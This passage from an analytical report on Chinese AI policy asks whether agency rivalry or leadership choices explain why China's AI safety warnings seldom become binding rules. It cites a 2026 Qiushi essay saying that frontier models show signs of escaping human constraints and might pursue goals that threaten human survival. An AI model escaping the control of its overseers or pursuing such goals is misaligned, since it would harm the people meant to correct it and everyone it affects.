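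Leaders may also have chosen this difference in strictness. China enforces its rules on political content, which protect Party rule, but leaves the passages on weapons and loss of control in TC260's framework as guidance. The State Council, not a ministry pursuing its own interests, issued AI Plus, which set the adoption targets.

### Testing the explanations on China's diplomacy

The AI summits offer little support for the bureaucratic explanation. MOST represented China at both Bletchley and New Delhi, even though MIIT and the NDRC had gained influence at its expense between the two summits. China accepted both the Bletchley declaration, which concerned frontier risks, and the New Delhi declaration, which concerned growth and access. MOST was comfortable with either subject, which suggests that it was presenting national policy to two different hosts.

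CnAISDA is the best evidence for the bureaucratic politics explanation. Informed observers heard that parts of the government competed to own it, and most of the contenders ended up with a share. Mertha's revision also fits this case, because the people who built CnAISDA were mostly scholars and scientists who had learned about safety institutes from foreign colleagues. But the contest was over ownership, and agencies can compete to own an institution while agreeing completely about what it should do.

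The network's history also fits two of the rival explanations. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions, which fits the explanation based on audience. They also say foreign attention helped the cause of AI safety within China. Chinese scientists had worried about AI safety since the late 2010s, and their inclusion at the Bletchley summit made it a respectable policy concern, though it still ranked below economic growth. Leaders then had a network that could represent China without restricting anyone.

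WAICO is in tension with China's support for the UN, but divergent agency priorities explain this poorly. The MFA argues for both UN leadership and WAICO. The foreign minister signed the WAICO agreement, his ministry collected further signatures, and Xi announced the result. If agencies with different goals had produced the contradiction, we would expect the MFA to defend the UN and another body to promote WAICO. The leadership evidently saw no need to choose, probably because WAICO lets China help set an agenda that it would have to negotiate with almost every other government at the UN.

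The economic agencies influenced WAICO. Its role in matching countries that need AI with suppliers would suit MIIT, the NDRC and Shanghai. Their influence affects what the organisation will do and could easily make safety even less of a priority, but it does not explain why China wanted the organisation.

Moving the American talks to He Lifeng does not appear to have been a victory for economic officials, because the agenda did not shift towards their concerns. The most important economic item, chip controls, was not on the agenda, and the main result was a plan for the two countries to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents. This evidence is imperfect because the United States had excluded chips, but He Lifeng's team still went ahead with a safety subject.

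According to Chatham House, Vice Premier Liu He handled trade negotiations with the first Trump administration, and the work went back to a vice minister of commerce when trade became less of a priority under Biden. Beijing seems to set its negotiator's rank by the importance of the subject and the counterpart, and the 2026 talks fit that pattern. The bureaucratic explanation fits what happened afterwards better, since the two governments agreed on an alert channel before anyone had announced which Chinese agency would answer it.

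### Did official views change?

Several Chinese agencies began to put more emphasis on AI safety at about the same time in 2026. In July, Xi spoke of forestalling loss of control. The MFA's AI coordinator mentioned attacks on infrastructure in August, and TC260 rewrote its framework in September. The NDRC had put safety last among its priorities in July, but by November it was proposing safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Agencies with fixed and separate agendas would be less likely to move together. They were probably all reacting to the year's cyber incidents, and perhaps also to a signal from top leaders.

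Changing views explain the growing number of warnings better than they explain the delay in turning them into duties. The State Council first promised to work towards an AI law in 2023, the year China signed the Bletchley declaration on frontier risks. Three years is not long for a major Chinese law, but the generative AI measures show that the government can regulate quickly by other means. TC260's planned mandatory standard on agents, which would require a way to shut them down, may begin to narrow the gap if it is adopted despite the objections.

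The intended audience explains much of the wording. The MFA complained about technology restrictions in a speech at the UN but left them out of the plan it was presenting there. But China's domestic AI Plus document, written for Chinese officials, also says little about severe risks, so the gap cannot come only from what China tells foreigners.

### What Xi's own texts say

In his speech at WAIC, Xi called first for driving innovation through openness, and second for becoming more aware of risk and keeping AI safe and controllable. His other two main points concerned exchange between civilisations and global governance. Because he called for both growth and safety in the same speech, both could have become national policy without any disagreement between ministries.

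The pairing of development and security is much older than China's worries about frontier AI. In a July 2026 speech for the Communist Party's 105th anniversary, which was not specifically about AI, Xi told the Party to coordinate the two, according to Xinhua's *《求是》杂志发表习近平总书记重要文章《在庆祝中国共产党成立105周年大会上的讲话》* (2026). He also insisted on the centralised, unified leadership of the Party's top body.

Xi has backed that insistence with institutions such as the central commissions for cyberspace and science. Leaders also rearrange agencies that displease them. According to Chatham House, the Politburo restructured the NDRC three times in 15 years to limit its power and reduce complaints from other agencies. If leaders had thought growth was crowding out AI safety, they could have moved the coordinating job to the CAC or MOST. As far as outsiders can tell, they gave it to the NDRC instead, soon after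 ChatGPT appeared.

Defenders of the bureaucratic explanation can reasonably reply that a phrase such as "coordinate development and security" leaves open which should take priority when the two conflict. The phrase may itself be a compromise, worded so that every agency can quote the half it likes. Jones and Hameiri's argument depends on this sort of broad guidance. Centralisation can also make the problem worse if officials wait for a signal from a few very busy people.

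On this answer, however, leaders first decided to pursue both goals without resolving the conflicts between them, and the agencies then interpreted that instruction. The agencies' different priorities would influence how wide the gap becomes in a particular document or rule, but the leaders would still have decided to accept a gap.

### The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), published a much stronger warning than Chen's. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival.

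According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), Matt Sheehan called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet. jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. The essay did not call for AI development to slow down.

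#### Who wrote it?

The byline gives only the name Qing Yuan, with no post or institution. This is unusual for a journal in which senior officials, such as CAC head Zhuang Rongwen, publish under their own names.

Qing Yuan is probably a pen name. Tsai Wen-hsuan, a political scientist at Taiwan's Academia Sinica, explains in *中共內部的政治暗碼* ("Political codes inside the Chinese Communist Party") that Party bodies and leaders often speak through writing groups with invented personal names. The name usually sounds like a reference to the body behind it. "Zhong Zuwen", for example, stands for the writing group of the Central Organisation Department.

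The name Qing Yuan does not clearly point to any institution. It resembles "Zheng Qingyuan", a byline on commentaries about political reform that appears in a China Media Project list, but similar characters do not prove a connection. The journal's editorial board has used a different pseudonym, Qiu Shi. The translator of *We Must Grasp Ideological Work with a Firm Hand* (Qiu Shi, 2014) took that name as a sign that the essay expressed the board's opinion. The AI essay's author and their institution remain unidentified.

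#### How much authority does it carry?

*Qiushi* is a public institution directly under the Party's Central Committee, according to State Media Monitor's *Qiushi* (2026), and Party dues help pay for its circulation. CSIS's *Original Source* calls it a highly authoritative guide to the official Party position and a useful source of early signs of future policy. Publication there means that senior editors found the warning acceptable, not that the Politburo had adopted it.

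Eleven days later, the journal's website drew more attention to the warning by publishing a shortened version of the essay, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), which kept the sentence about human survival but dropped the policy proposals. It appeared under a different byline, Shi Shuo Xin Yu, and named Sheng Wei and Zhou Luming as its planners. They may have had nothing to do with the original, but the editors evidently did not regret publishing the warning.

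#### Several inconsistencies in one text

Much of the gap appears within Qing Yuan's essay alone. After raising the possibility of human extinction, it recommended starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. It called for safety red lines but did not define any, and it said industry should have reasonable room to experiment.

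Qing Yuan treats the UN similarly, criticising unnamed countries for bypassing it to form small clubs while praising WAICO as a response to the needs of developing countries. The essay suggests a way to reconcile these positions by describing the UN as the most authoritative and representative forum, but one that has struggled to coordinate AI governance, and WAICO as an additional multilateral platform alongside it. A critic could still ask why China's new organisation counts as multilateral when the essay calls other countries' groups clubs. Qing Yuan would presumably answer that WAICO admits developing countries, while the clubs ignore them.

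The essay reported that criminals had used open-source tools to mass-produce false content, and that a single flaw in an open model had hurt companies in dozens of countries. It then recommended developing safety tools and sharing them as open source. The two positions do not really conflict, because they concern different kinds of software.

One essay in a Party journal contains most of the inconsistencies, which suggests that separate agencies aren't needed to produce them. The essay's safety proposals also follow Xi closely. Its call for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response repeats a list from his July speech in the same order. Only its language about survival goes clearly further than Xi's.

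The essay is weaker evidence because its author is unknown. Several agencies may have contributed paragraphs or cleared the draft, which would make the essay a product of bargaining. Tsai adds that party norms discourage officials from openly promoting their department's interests, so a pen name can let an institution do it indirectly. Someone who wants stricter AI rules might have used *Qiushi* to press for them. But the essay's proposals do not obviously favour one agency, and they include no new powers for any agency.

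### What a documented dispute looks like

Divergent agency priorities are better documented in China's foreign aid than in its AI governance. MOFCOM, which carried out many aid projects, wanted aid to bring business to Chinese state companies. The MFA wanted it to improve relations with the recipient and strengthen China's position in international organisations. Chatham House reports that the two ministries had frequent disputes and that neither could veto the other's proposals. In 2018 the government created the China International Development Cooperation Agency to improve coordination.

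In this case, the parties, their preferences and the subject of the dispute are all identifiable, and leaders reorganised the government partly in response. Belt and Road projects produced similar disagreements. The Ministry of Finance wanted loans that borrowers would repay, while the Ministry of Transport cared more about finishing railways quickly. Four ministries shared the main responsibility, with the NDRC coordinating, and another 15 bodies had a say in which projects counted.

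AI has no equally well-documented case. The closest are the contest over CnAISDA, which was about ownership, and the complaints about TC260's standard for agents, which came from unnamed participants. The two international plans that MIIT and the NDRC released on the same day in July 2026 resemble the "land rush" over the Belt and Road, because agencies saw that the leadership valued AI cooperation and each wanted to contribute. This can waste effort, but both plans treated safety in much the same way.

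Disputes about AI may become more like those over aid once WAICO and the promised training centres need funding. Officials will have to decide whether a computing project should go to the country that needs it most, the one whose vote matters most or the one where Chinese companies have the best prospects. MOFCOM, the MFA and the NDRC could easily disagree, which would affect who gets help more than it would affect model safety.

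Cyber policy is a closer comparison because it involves many of the same agencies. The Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police, and the CAC both claimed responsibility for protecting critical information infrastructure, such as the networks that run power grids and banks. The CAC published draft rules in July 2017, but the State Council did not issue the final regulation until 2021. The regulation assigned the ministry to guide and supervise the protection work and left the CAC with overall coordination. This division of powers suggests that rivalry caused part of the four-year delay, though other difficulties probably contributed.

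Meanwhile, China's position abroad changed little. Sovereignty was a central principle of the international cyberspace strategy that the MFA and the CAC jointly published in March 2017, and it has remained central since. Agencies can therefore compete for years over who enforces a policy at home without making China's diplomacy inconsistent.

Leaders have also overcome such divisions when they wanted a quick result. In September 2015, when the Obama administration was threatening sanctions over commercial hacking, Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Party's top law-and-order official, to the United States as a special envoy. Later that month, Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to benefit its companies. As with He Lifeng in 2026, China chose a senior official who could speak for the leadership instead of waiting for its agencies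 to settle which of them was responsible for the issue.

China's security agencies strongly influenced whether it kept the 2015 promise. Whether China keeps any promise about military AI or incident alerts could depend on such agencies too. Agency interests may therefore affect what happens after an agreement more than what China says before it.

### Do other governments show the same gap?

Divergent agency priorities do explain the gap. In the United States, Asia Society says the Office of the National Cyber Director made a "major power play" to lead on frontier models, although the office's expertise is in network defence. The National Security Agency also expected a large role, while the White House science office mostly promoted AI. The June 2026 executive order set up classified tests for models with advanced cyber abilities but left participation voluntary. Washington thus also had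 serious warnings, competing agencies and few binding duties.

The European Union has gone further in making its rules binding, but it has faced the same pressure. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, partly to reduce the burden on companies.

Given this comparison, the gap is unlikely to be caused by something peculiar to the Party-state. Economic competition is a more general cause. Asia Society notes that American policymakers often judge proposed rules by whether they would help China, and Rao reports that Beijing rejected American calls in September 2026 to slow down. Either government might fear that strict rules for its own companies would let the other country's companies get ahead.

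A comparison with the United States cannot entirely rule out bureaucratic causes, because American agencies quarrel too. American officials and companies leak, testify and complain to reporters, so outsiders can often see which agency wanted what. In China, the same argument might take place entirely in unpublished drafts that agencies countersign.
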